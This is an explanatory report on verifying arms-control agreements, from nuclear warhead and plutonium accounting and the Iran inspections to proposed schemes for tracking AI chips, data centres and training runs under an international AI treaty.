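| Limit for each side | Cheating side's total | Its advantage | Honest side's warheads after an attack by the hidden 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
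| 4,000 | 4,100 | 2.5% | 3,900 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 10% | 900 |
| 200 | 300 | 50% | 100 |
| 100 | 200 | 100% | 0 |
| 0 | 100 | Only side with warheads | 0 |

At a limit of 4,000, the honest side could still retaliate with 3,900 warheads, so the cheat would gain almost nothing from its hidden ones. Under a complete ban, the cheat would have a nuclear monopoly. The assumption is crude, because one warhead might destroy a whole air base but could not reliably hit a submarine at sea. A country with missile submarines would be safer at low limits than the table suggests.

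The time available to respond also changes with the size of the stockpile. An honest state with 4,000 warheads already has the means to respond, but one with none would have to build some first. Fetter notes that nobody could give timely warning if a state deployed finished warheads from a hidden store. Even a few warheads could be significant under a complete ban, so the two standards lead to almost the same requirement.

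Governments can also make a small hidden stock less useful. Fetter suggests missile defences, promises to help the victims of a nuclear attack, and preparations to rebuild arsenals quickly. However, if states keep the capacity to make warheads, inspectors will find it harder to confirm that those states have eliminated all their warheads.

A government could weigh the remaining risk by accepting a treaty if:

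*benefit of the treaty > chance that the rival cheats × chance that inspectors miss it × harm if they do*

Suppose an undetected violation would do 50 times as much harm as the treaty would do good. If inspectors would miss a violation 48 per cent of the time, the treaty is worthwhile only if the chance of cheating is below about 4 per cent. If they would miss it 15 per cent of the time, the government could accept a chance of up to about 13 per cent. These figures are invented. Better inspections would also deter some cheating. The government has to measure the treaty's benefit against having no treaty, which would leave the rival free to build warheads openly.

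Fetter thinks the risk depends far less on the quality of inspections than on whether a state might become hostile and how useful a few warheads would be to it. South Africa had no nuclear-armed enemy and little to gain from keeping a bomb, and he considers this a major reason others believed its declaration. But he acknowledges that the mere possibility of a hidden stock could undermine confidence if relations deteriorated.

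### Three inspections a year, or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed how many on-site inspections to allow each year. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three and the United States asked for seven.

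Daley argues that both numbers reflected how much uncertainty a government thought it should accept, not a technical calculation. Inspections also gave the other side a chance to spy.

Science alone could not settle the question. Suppose a country conducts one secret test in a year. Suppose also that inspectors visit the sites of suspicious tremors chosen at random, and always recognise a test when they visit its site.

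| Suspicious tremors | Chance of finding the test with three inspections | With seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 7% |
| 10 | 30% | 70% |

Three inspections with good seismology would have been more likely to detect a secret test than seven with poor seismology. But even the best result in the table leaves a 30 per cent chance of missing the test, so each government would still have had to decide how much one secret test mattered.

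Experts also disagreed about how well a country could muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but estimates of its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and containment. Opponents of the ban chose assumptions that made cheating look easy, while supporters emphasised how difficult it would be and the consequences of getting caught.

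Besides the quota, disagreements over inspection procedures and the treaty's wording were also obstacles. Washington had considered three inspections too few, and the treaty the two sides signed later that year did not ban the underground tests it had wanted to inspect. Someone who expected the Soviet Union to cheat could still defend that outcome, because an ineffective ban would have restrained only the side that obeyed it.

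An international Group of Scientific Experts later spent two decades developing and testing methods that became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley sees this as evidence that technical work can come before political agreement. If governments have already agreed on what their instruments can detect, politicians will find it harder to present an objection to the treaty as a technical problem.

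### Leaving the warheads until last

In 2017 Podvig and Rodgers proposed deferred verification, which postpones the most sensitive checks, for a treaty that would ban further production of fissile material for weapons. *Projects on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2025) also describes a later version by Podvig for states that want to dismantle their arsenals. The basic procedure is as follows:

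1. The state divides its nuclear complex in two. The closed part contains the warheads and the sites that work on them. The open part contains everything else, including civilian industry.
2. It declares exactly how much plutonium and HEU is in the closed part. This should be possible because weapons plants weigh the components they make.
3. Inspectors stay out of the closed part. In the open part, they measure material and reconstruct past production.
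4. When the state dismantles warheads, it converts the material into a form that reveals no design secrets and moves it to the open part. Inspectors measure it and subtract it from the declared total.
5. Once the state says the closed part is empty, inspectors go in to check.

Nobody has to authenticate a warhead or build an information barrier, but inspectors have to wait a long time to learn whether the declared total was right. Suppose two states each declare 10,000 kg of plutonium in their closed parts, but one has 10,500 kg.

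| | Honest state | Cheating state |
|---|---|---|
| Declared at the start | 10,000 kg | 10,000 kg |
| Actually there at the start | 10,000 kg | 10,500 kg |
| Released and measured after 15 years | 6,000 kg | 6,000 kg |
| Inspectors' figure for what remains | 4,000 kg | 4,000 kg |
| What actually remains | 4,000 kg | 4,500 kg |
| Left after the state releases all it declared | 0 kg | 500 kg |

The inspectors' records for the two states are identical until the end, even though the cheating state has 62 extra significant quantities. Either state could also turn closed material into new warheads without changing its total, so a treaty that limited the number of warheads would need a separate check.

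To escape detection, the cheating state must remove the 500 kg before the final inspection. It could smuggle the plutonium to a secret site or another country, or take it away and bring it back later. Inspectors would therefore need to monitor the boundary from the start, using satellites to watch for unusual movements and radiation detectors at the exits.

The state could also stop releasing material, so the final check would never happen. Even a willing state might take a long time. Fetter expected a full accounting of material perhaps decades after the warheads were gone, partly because in 1996 the United States had no plant to process their plutonium cores and no plans to build one. He thought the prospect of this check would give states a powerful incentive to declare accurate figures. That incentive would be weak if officials didn't expect anyone to empty the closed part in their lifetimes.

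Deferred verification does not help inspectors find plutonium that the state hid elsewhere before drawing the boundary. They would still have to look for it in the accounts of past production and waste. These would mostly be in the open part, where inspectors could investigate more freely, but old waste would be no easier to measure.

### Demonstrating compliance without a treaty

A state might want to show that it is keeping a promise even if it has no treaty with its rivals, and this situation may become more common. *Prospects for Nuclear Verification in Times of Uncertainty and Crises* (VCDNP, 2026) reports on a workshop held the day before New START expired, which the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) helped to organise. The report describes treaty-based nuclear verification as in decline and predicts that the next treaties will be much more complex because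 the parties will have to verify warheads.

In *Verification Without a Treaty*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Patton and Podvig (2025) suggest an alternative called demonstrative verification, in which a state would act on its own to prove to an international audience that it was complying. According to *Projects on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, this would require a detailed protocol and open data instead of intelligence estimates, and the state might invite independent observers.

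In March 2023 the institute ran a mock inspection at a former Swiss air-defence site near Menzingen to practise confirming that a military facility had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state could invite observers to carry out such an inspection at a real base.

The weakness is that the state decides what to show. Suppose it says that 50 bases have no warheads, but five of them do. If the state chooses which ten bases the observers visit, it will choose empty ones, but if the observers choose ten at random, they have about a 69 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the five. A state that wanted others to believe it should therefore publish the full list first and let outsiders choose. Even then, the observers would learn nothing about a warehouse that was not on the list.

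### Ignorance that better measurements cannot remove

Some of the uncertainty comes from how institutions behave. Kretzschmar, Ostermann and Rademacher (2026) expect nuclear archaeology to leave significant uncertainty because information is missing and some plants operated in complicated ways for decades. They argue that verification is a social and political process as well as a technical one, and they study how it produces "nonknowledge". They want verifiers to identify the sources of uncertainty more precisely, including the non-technical ones, so that governments can cope with it better.

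South Africa measured its waste badly, records in Britain were destroyed, and the amount of plutonium in each type of warhead is secret. A better detector would not let an inspector recover the lost records or override the secrecy, so some uncertainty about a stockpile declaration would remain.

Better data analysis can still reduce the remaining uncertainty, as it did in the simulated test on reprocessing waste and in the South African audit. But the inspectors in South Africa also needed records and interviews, so the improvement there depended on the state's cooperation as well.

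The benefit of better analysis depends on where the error comes from. Suppose measurement error and missing records each contribute a standard error of 1 tonne. If the two are independent, the total standard error is the square root of 1² + 1², or 1.41 tonnes. Halving the measurement error reduces the total to 1.12 tonnes, only 21 per cent less. Eliminating it would still leave 1 tonne from the missing records. Deliberate gaps are worse than this calculation implies, because a cheat would destroy the most revealing records.

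### Iran's enriched uranium

In Iran, inspectors lost track of material that they had already measured. When Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, Iran had an estimated 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). This included 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. If all of it was at 60 per cent:

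- 440.9 kg × 60% ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235
- 265 kg ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6 significant quantities
- 8 kg unverified × 60% ÷ 25 kg ≈ 0.2 significant quantities

Before the war, inspectors had verified all but about a fifth of one significant quantity of this uranium. Now they cannot account for any of the 10.6 significant quantities. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said the stock could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to build them.

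The inspectors stopped work when the attacks began, and the IAEA decided by the end of June to withdraw them. The agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reports that Iran passed a law suspending cooperation in July, agreed on inspection procedures in September and cancelled that agreement in November. Iran let inspectors into only those sites that the bombing had not affected. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The images could not show whether the vehicles were removing the uranium.

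The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. By June the agency could not give the size, composition or location of the enriched uranium stockpile. It circulated its latest report on 13 November 2026, 17 months after the first attacks. Its goal is to detect a diversion of HEU within one month. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) explains that Iran refuses to discuss monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. Inspectors had visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant in the previous quarter. Iran also complained about a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme.

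The November report also expressed growing concern about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit the next day. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency also does not know how many centrifuges Iran has, because inspectors have had no access since February 2021 to the workshops that make them.

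Without inspections, governments have to rely on intelligence. FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026) says Iran is not believed to have recovered the uranium from the bombed sites, but that nobody knows whether it survived the strikes. FDD is a Washington think tank that favours continued pressure on Iran. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) warned that relying on each country's own estimates would leave diplomats without agreed facts to negotiate from.

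Better instruments would not solve this problem, because inspectors already know how to measure enriched uranium. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA's board on 19 November that there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out.

Detecting a violation also does not guarantee a response. In September the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to refer Iran to the UN Security Council. The four Western governments had introduced the resolution with 13 co-sponsors, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). But China and Russia voted against it, and both can veto sanctions in the Council.

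If inspectors return to Iran, they may still be unable to account for everything. If they recovered 400 kg of the 60 per cent uranium, the missing 40.9 kg would contain about 24.5 kg of uranium-235, almost exactly one significant quantity. The bombing might have scattered it, or Iran might have moved it. The IAEA's inspections in states without nuclear weapons are designed to detect a gap of that size, but it would be undetectable in Russia's accounts, where the margin of error is more than 1,000 significant quantities.

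## Declaring AI chips and data centres, and finding those left out

Several groups have proposed international agreements to limit the training of large AI models. Under most of these proposals, inspectors would check compliance by keeping track of computer chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, running for weeks or months. The chips are expensive, come from a few factories and use a lot of electricity, so they are easier to monitor than software or data. Each state would declare its chips and the data centres that house them, and inspectors would have to find out whether it had left any out.

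No such agreement is in force. The proposed limits usually apply to the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would cover retraining some existing models. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building.

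*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four of them cap training compute, one at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. Daley considers a weaker agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without capping their size.

### Why undeclared chips need different evidence

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say inspectors must check both that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. An undeclared use could take place in a known data centre or in a cluster (a group of chips working together) that the inspectors don't know exists.

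Inspectors could check declared chips with power meters, devices that read the traffic between chips, and security features inside the chips. These methods work only on chips that inspectors can reach, so, like warhead tests, they would not reveal chips hidden elsewhere.

To find undeclared clusters, Baker and colleagues would track chips from the factory to their destruction, set up whistleblower programmes, interview staff and draw on national intelligence. They treat satellite images and inspections of suspect sites only as supplements, because a state could put a data centre underground or inside another kind of building, or spread its chips over many small sites. Chips that could run only approved work would make a hidden cluster useless, but Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current chips would withstand a determined state.

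A state that wants to cheat can choose which check to evade, so the whole system is only about as good as its weakest check. If inspectors would catch a forbidden training run 95 per cent of the time on declared chips but only 30 per cent of the time on a hidden cluster, the state would use a hidden cluster, and raising the 95 per cent to 99 would make no difference. A state might also combine a little undeclared capacity of each kind, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit.

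### A material balance for chips

Inspectors could draw up a balance for chips much as they would for plutonium:

*unexplained chips = chips made − unsold chips − chips scrapped or broken − chips traced to owners*

Koopmanschap and Barten give figures for a rough version, taken from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and data centres.

| | Millions |
|---|---|
| Chips made | 20.2 |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 |
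| Attributed to Chinese customers as a group | 1.12 |
| Other owners, some known and some not | 3.36 |

They think investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million with more work, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. The one million figure is their judgement, and nobody has done the tracing.

The units that Koopmanschap and Barten call chips are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts chips to this unit by dividing a chip's peak speed by an H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world total, so the world total is about 20 million.

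The figure for traced chips fits too. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025:

- 20.2 million × 71% ≈ 14.3 million
- xAI, the developer of the Grok models, had about 0.55 million
- CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, had about 0.85 million
- 14.3 + 0.55 + 0.85 = 15.7 million

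The "traced" chips are therefore probably the estimated holdings of seven companies. Nobody followed 15.7 million individual chips to their owners.

The balance covers chips sold up to the end of 2025, and it is already out of date. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, about a tenth of the 2025 total.

It is also much less precise than it appears in the table. Epoch works mainly from company revenues, average prices and analysts' estimates. It puts the capacity of Google's own chips at between 3.1 million and 4.5 million H100-equivalents. That 1.4 million range is wider than the one million that might be unaccounted for, so the gap may be only an error in the estimates.

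Two lines of the equation, unsold stock and failed chips, are hardly covered. Epoch starts from sales, so it leaves out unsold stock, and Nvidia alone held inventory worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. Epoch also describes its total as cumulative sales, which would include chips that have since failed. An inspector would have to fill in both lines. A state could hide working chips by overstating how many had failed, just as it could hide plutonium by exaggerating its waste. If a state with a million chips reported that 5 per cent had broken when only 2 per cent had, it could keep 30,000 working chips off its declaration. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips and certify their destruction, which would also stop anyone from repairing them for secret use.

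Governments could do much better than Epoch by obtaining the sales records of chipmakers and server manufacturers. But they would still have to find the chips, because a record that Microsoft bought a chip doesn't show which building the chip is in. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had identified the data centres holding 15 per cent of the world's AI chips. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44 per cent of global capacity at 86 sites. Most of the rest is probably in ordinary commercial data centres that Epoch has not yet catalogued.

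### Smuggled chips

The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that they brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Chinese customers had legally bought about 400,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips since 2022, so they may have obtained more from smugglers than from Nvidia's official sales.

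Epoch thinks most of the smuggled chips passed through server assemblers or smaller cloud companies in Asia, not through the largest American buyers. If so, they belong among the 3.36 million with other owners in the balance and would make up between a tenth and a half of that number.

In 2026 US prosecutors accused several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of shipping at least $500 million and possibly as much as $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to China. At roughly $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server and networking, that would be 10,000 to 50,000 chips. If the accusation is true, a single smuggling operation could have supplied a large cluster.

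Another allegation is that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia, and that the missing chips may have gone to China. Nuclear inspectors calculate the same kind of inventory difference. With access to order records and the right to count chips, inspectors could make this comparison at every large buyer.

China might declare smuggled chips, especially if the agreement did not penalise the buyers. But the buyers have had good reason to keep quiet, so officials may not know where all the chips are. China could then submit an incomplete declaration without intending to deceive anyone.

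### How small a data centre satellites can find

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the cooling equipment is often the best sign of a data centre from above. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this sign is weaker for smaller facilities.

| Capacity in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Appearance from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres |
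| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody has tried to hide them. This threshold depends on one 2025 study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a classifier for recognising data centres. The classifier identified every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW.

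Four is a very small sample, and a method that could find half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time. The largest data centre the study missed used only 3.2 MW, so the real threshold could be well below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the study does not establish the smallest detectable size and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

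Electricity records could help find undeclared data centres, because a data centre draws a lot of power day and night. But so do smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW, enough to power a thousand clusters of 10,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting every site with very high power use, including all aluminium smelters, in case a state has converted one into a data centre. A state could also keep a data centre out of the records by generating its own electricity.

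Undeclared data centres are much harder to find when a state deliberately hides them. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state would find it difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule out hidden facilities of between 10,000 and 100,000. The largest known data centre had a capacity of 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

### Data centres under the sea

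One suggested hiding place for undeclared AI chips is the seabed. Microsoft ran 864 servers in a sealed steel capsule off the Orkney Islands from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates commercial capsules off Hainan. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examined whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents this way.

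Such a cluster would use 150 to 200 MW and fill 75 to 100 capsules. Undersea cables can easily carry that much power, and seawater would cool the capsules. Repairs would be the main difficulty. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 would have about 47 interruptions a day. Technicians often fix such faults by unplugging a part or cleaning a cable, which they could not do inside a sealed capsule. A state would have to install a lot of spare equipment and accept long delays.

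Once the cluster was running, it would be hard to find. Teague and colleagues calculate how much 200 MW of heat would warm the sea if a current of 0.17 metres a second flowed across capsules spread over a width of 100 metres, and the heat mixed through the top 10 metres of water:

*200,000,000 watts ÷ (4,000,000 × 0.17 × 100 × 10) ≈ 0.3°C*

The 4,000,000 is the energy in joules needed to warm a cubic metre of seawater by one degree. Natural variation in surface temperature is at least as large as the result, and coastal currents are usually faster, which would dilute the heat further.

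Listening for the cluster would work slightly better, because its transformers would hum at 100 or 120 Hz. But the sensors would probably have to be within 5 to 20 km of it, which would usually put them inside the other state's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also make the same hum.

Inspectors would have a much better chance of finding a seabed data centre while it was being built. Only about 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables a cluster would need, and satellites can track them. Teague and colleagues therefore consider the seabed an unlikely choice. A state could more easily use a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where chips would arrive in normal deliveries and technicians could come and go without attracting attention. Inspectors should worry more about these sites, since they need no unusual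 ships, shipyards or excavation.

### What a hidden cluster could train

Whether a hidden cluster matters depends on what it could train. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Suppose a training run achieves 40 per cent of that speed and lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

- One H100: 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations
- 10,000 H100s: 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations
- 1,000,000 H100s: 3.1 × 10²⁷ operations

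A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could therefore reach 31 times the strictest proposed limit, but only 3 per cent of the most permissive one. A million chips working together could exceed all the proposed limits. The smuggled chips could perform between 0.9 × 10²⁷ and 5 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days if gathered into one cluster, though they have probably gone to many buyers.

The same arithmetic shows how small a cluster inspectors would have to find to enforce each limit.

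| Limit on one training run | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days | Approximate power | Would satellites find an undisguised cluster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 320 | 0.3 MW | Very unlikely |
| 10²⁵ operations | 3,200 | 3 MW | Doubtful |
| 10²⁷ operations | 320,000 | 320 MW | Almost certainly |

These clusters are the closest equivalent to a significant quantity of plutonium. If a million H100-equivalents were unaccounted for, they would amount to about three significant quantities under a limit of 10²⁷ and about 3,100 under a limit of 10²⁴. A government that wants a strict limit because it fears powerful AI also needs far better evidence that nobody has hidden chips. A cheat who could wait a year would need only about a quarter as many chips as the table shows.

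Inspectors would also have little time. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in about three days if each chip sustained about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Scher and colleagues base their inspection schedule on an estimate of 1.2 days, which implies about 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Days to reach 10²⁴ operations (Scher and colleagues) | Deadline for registering the cluster |
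|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 | Day 100 |
| 16 | 731 | Year 2 |

Under this schedule, inspectors would begin monitoring most clusters at about the time those clusters could first break the limit. The largest data centres hold most of the chips, so inspectors could cover most of the world's capacity quickly. But the schedule depends on owners reporting their chips or on investigators finding them. A state that had hidden a cluster of 10,000 chips would miss the first deadline and could break the limit before the end of the week.

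### Where chips are easier to account for than plutonium

A state makes plutonium in its own plants and keeps the only records, but most states buy their AI chips from abroad. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore check a state's chip declaration against records that the state did not write.

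This would let inspectors detect hidden chips by random sampling, which they cannot do for hidden warheads. They would choose serial numbers at random from the manufacturer's list and ask to see those chips. If a state had received a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them to a hidden cluster, checking about 300 serial numbers would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one hidden chip. If the state had hidden only 320 chips, they would need to check about 9,300. Baker and colleagues propose repeating such random checks throughout each chip's life.

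The state could claim that a missing chip had broken or been sold abroad, so inspectors would also need proof of destruction and records of resale. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how some visits could be avoided by having a chip prove its rough location by how quickly it answers messages from servers around the world. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its answers, so current chips would probably need better protection.

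Sampling from the manufacturer's list works less well for China. Epoch estimates that Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the country's main source of new AI computing power, measured by rated speed. For Huawei's chips, inspectors would have to audit Chinese production records, and would face the kind of problem they had in South Africa.

The history of AI chips is also short. Most of the gap in the US plutonium account dates from before the late 1960s, whereas nearly all of the world's AI computing capacity dates from 2022 or later. Most of the engineers who made and sold the chips are still working, and the sales records are recent. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors tracked every new chip from the start of an agreement, they would have to search only for chips made before then.

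A working cluster also needs electricity, cooling, repairs and skilled people, while plutonium can sit in a vault for decades. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 529 to Llama 3, any of whom might have revealed the project if it had been secret. They expect this check on secrecy to weaken as AI takes over more of the work.

However, a state could keep its hidden chips switched off. Ten thousand H100s, at eight per server, would fill 1,250 servers, which would fit in an ordinary warehouse. The servers would give off no heat, so satellites would have nothing to detect until the state connected them. CoreWeave has said it installed more than 50,000 of Nvidia's newer chips within weeks of getting access to a finished data centre, so inspectors might have only a few weeks' warning.

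Chips go out of date quickly, which makes an old hidden stock less useful in a race. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity tripled in 2025. If it tripled again, a hidden stock of a million chips would fall from 5 per cent of the total to less than 2 per cent. But this helps only while others keep advancing. Under an agreement that stopped other countries from training larger models, the old chips would perform as many operations as before, and their owner might be the only one using chips for forbidden training.

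### Where chips are harder to account for

A given weapon design always needs the same amount of plutonium, but the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling as researchers find more efficient training methods. A fixed limit on operations therefore allows more capable models each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ operations today and the requirement halves every year, a rate invented for illustration. A cheat would need 320,000 H100s for a 90-day run now, 40,000 in three years and about 10,000 in five. The cluster would shrink from one of the most conspicuous industrial sites in a country to one that satellites could barely find. Because training requirements keep falling, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden clusters to be the first part of an agreement to fail.

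Newer chips also do more with the same electricity. Based on Epoch's figures, a 10 MW computer hall could run about 6,800 H100s, or enough of Nvidia's later Blackwell chips to match about 12,000 H100s. Satellites detect the cooling equipment, so the smallest facility they can find will hold more computing capacity with each generation of chips.

A state might not need a large site, because distributed training connects chips in many places to train one model. Scher and Thiergart give this as one reason to track chips instead of searching for data centres. A state could reach 10²⁷ operations in 90 days using 320 buildings with 1,000 H100s in each, and every building would look like a supermarket or a hotel from above.

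However, spreading the chips across buildings would bring more people into the secret. If each building had ten staff and each person had a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing the project in a year, as in the earlier example of a hidden warhead store, the chance of a leak would be about 96 per cent. For a single room with 320 H100s and ten staff, it would be 1 per cent. Whistleblowers are therefore a strong safeguard against a large distributed project but a weak one against a small cluster, which is all a cheat would need to break the strictest limit.

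The agreement could lower its limit as training became more efficient, but inspectors would have to find smaller clusters each time. Governments could also restrict research into better training methods, as Scher and colleagues propose, although a few researchers with computers are even harder to monitor than a room full of chips. Baker and colleagues think no agreement could keep a particular AI capability out of reach indefinitely. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced models and give governments time to prepare defences before others could build equally capable models.

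## Declaring AI models and training runs

An agreement on AI might require developers to declare their models and training runs as well as their chips. A model consists mainly of its weights, which are numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Inspectors can test a declared model for dangerous abilities, but it would be much harder to establish that a developer has no undeclared models.

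### Why models are harder to count than chips

If a state moves a chip from a declared site to a secret one, inspectors can notice that it is missing. But a model's weights are a file, and copying them leaves the original in place, so nothing would appear to be missing. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Shavit (2023) acknowledges in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that people could copy the weights of a forbidden model undetectably and run it on consumer graphics cards.

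Inspectors couldn't draw up a material balance for models either. The plutonium a state has produced must have gone somewhere, but one training run can yield any number of copies and versions. A developer can alter a model with further training, or use its answers to train a different one. The parties would have to agree on when an altered model counts as a new one.

Cryptographic proofs do not show that a developer has declared all its models. Baker and colleagues describe chips that sign certificates showing which code and data produced a model. But a certificate covers only the model the developer presents, just as a zero-knowledge test covers only the warhead presented for inspection. The developer could refuse to make certificates for a secret model, or could delete them, unless secure chips automatically certified everything they ran.

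Researchers therefore propose accounting for computing time. Baker and colleagues chose it over electricity, which has too many other uses, and over data and algorithms, which take up too little space. If inspectors know about every chip and can account for how nearly all of its time was used, a developer has little computing time left for a secret training run.

### Shavit's proposal

Later proposals build on the system that Shavit described in 2023:

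1. Governments track AI chips from the factory, so inspectors know who owns each one.
2. At random moments, on average once every ten days, built-in software on each chip saves the weights in its memory and records their hash. The owner cannot predict the moment and swap in innocent weights.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and the weights at intermediate stages.
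4. Inspectors choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
5. For each hash, the developer supplies a transcript of the run that produced those weights. Inspectors check it by repeating parts of the training.

A developer that had trained a forbidden model would have to hand over a transcript that revealed the violation, or try to forge one.

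If training runs were limited to about 10²⁵ operations, inspectors would need to check only about 770 of an owner's 100,000 H100s each year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. This applies only to runs that reach twice the limit, because weights saved before a run passes the limit do not prove a violation.

Shavit assumed that one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year. His formula gives these results for 20 million H100s, roughly the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025:

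| Limit on one training run | Chips to check each year | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 1.5 million | 1,500 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 150,000 | 150 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 1,500 | 2 |

The IAEA had about 280 inspectors in 2021, so a limit of 10²⁵ looks manageable, but a limit of 10²⁴ would require a much larger organisation.

The system depends on security features that many existing chips lack. Owners also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for the software to distinguish it from AI work. He would exempt some chips until researchers solved this problem. A developer could then train a secret model on the exempt chips, so inspectors would have to keep the number of exemptions small.

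### Explaining each chip's time

Scher and Thiergart, like Baker and colleagues, describe methods that do not rely on the chips themselves. The owner keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors confirm as much of it as they can. The owner must then show that too little unexplained time remains for a violation.

Inspectors could confirm a declared training run by repeating randomly chosen parts of it in a data centre that both sides trust. If the developer divided the run into 10,000 parts and falsified 3 per cent of them, inspectors who repeated 100 parts would have a 95 per cent chance of including a false one. This would take 1 per cent of the original run's computation. The results would not match exactly, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might invent records that pass this check,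 so inspectors would need further tests of the code and data.

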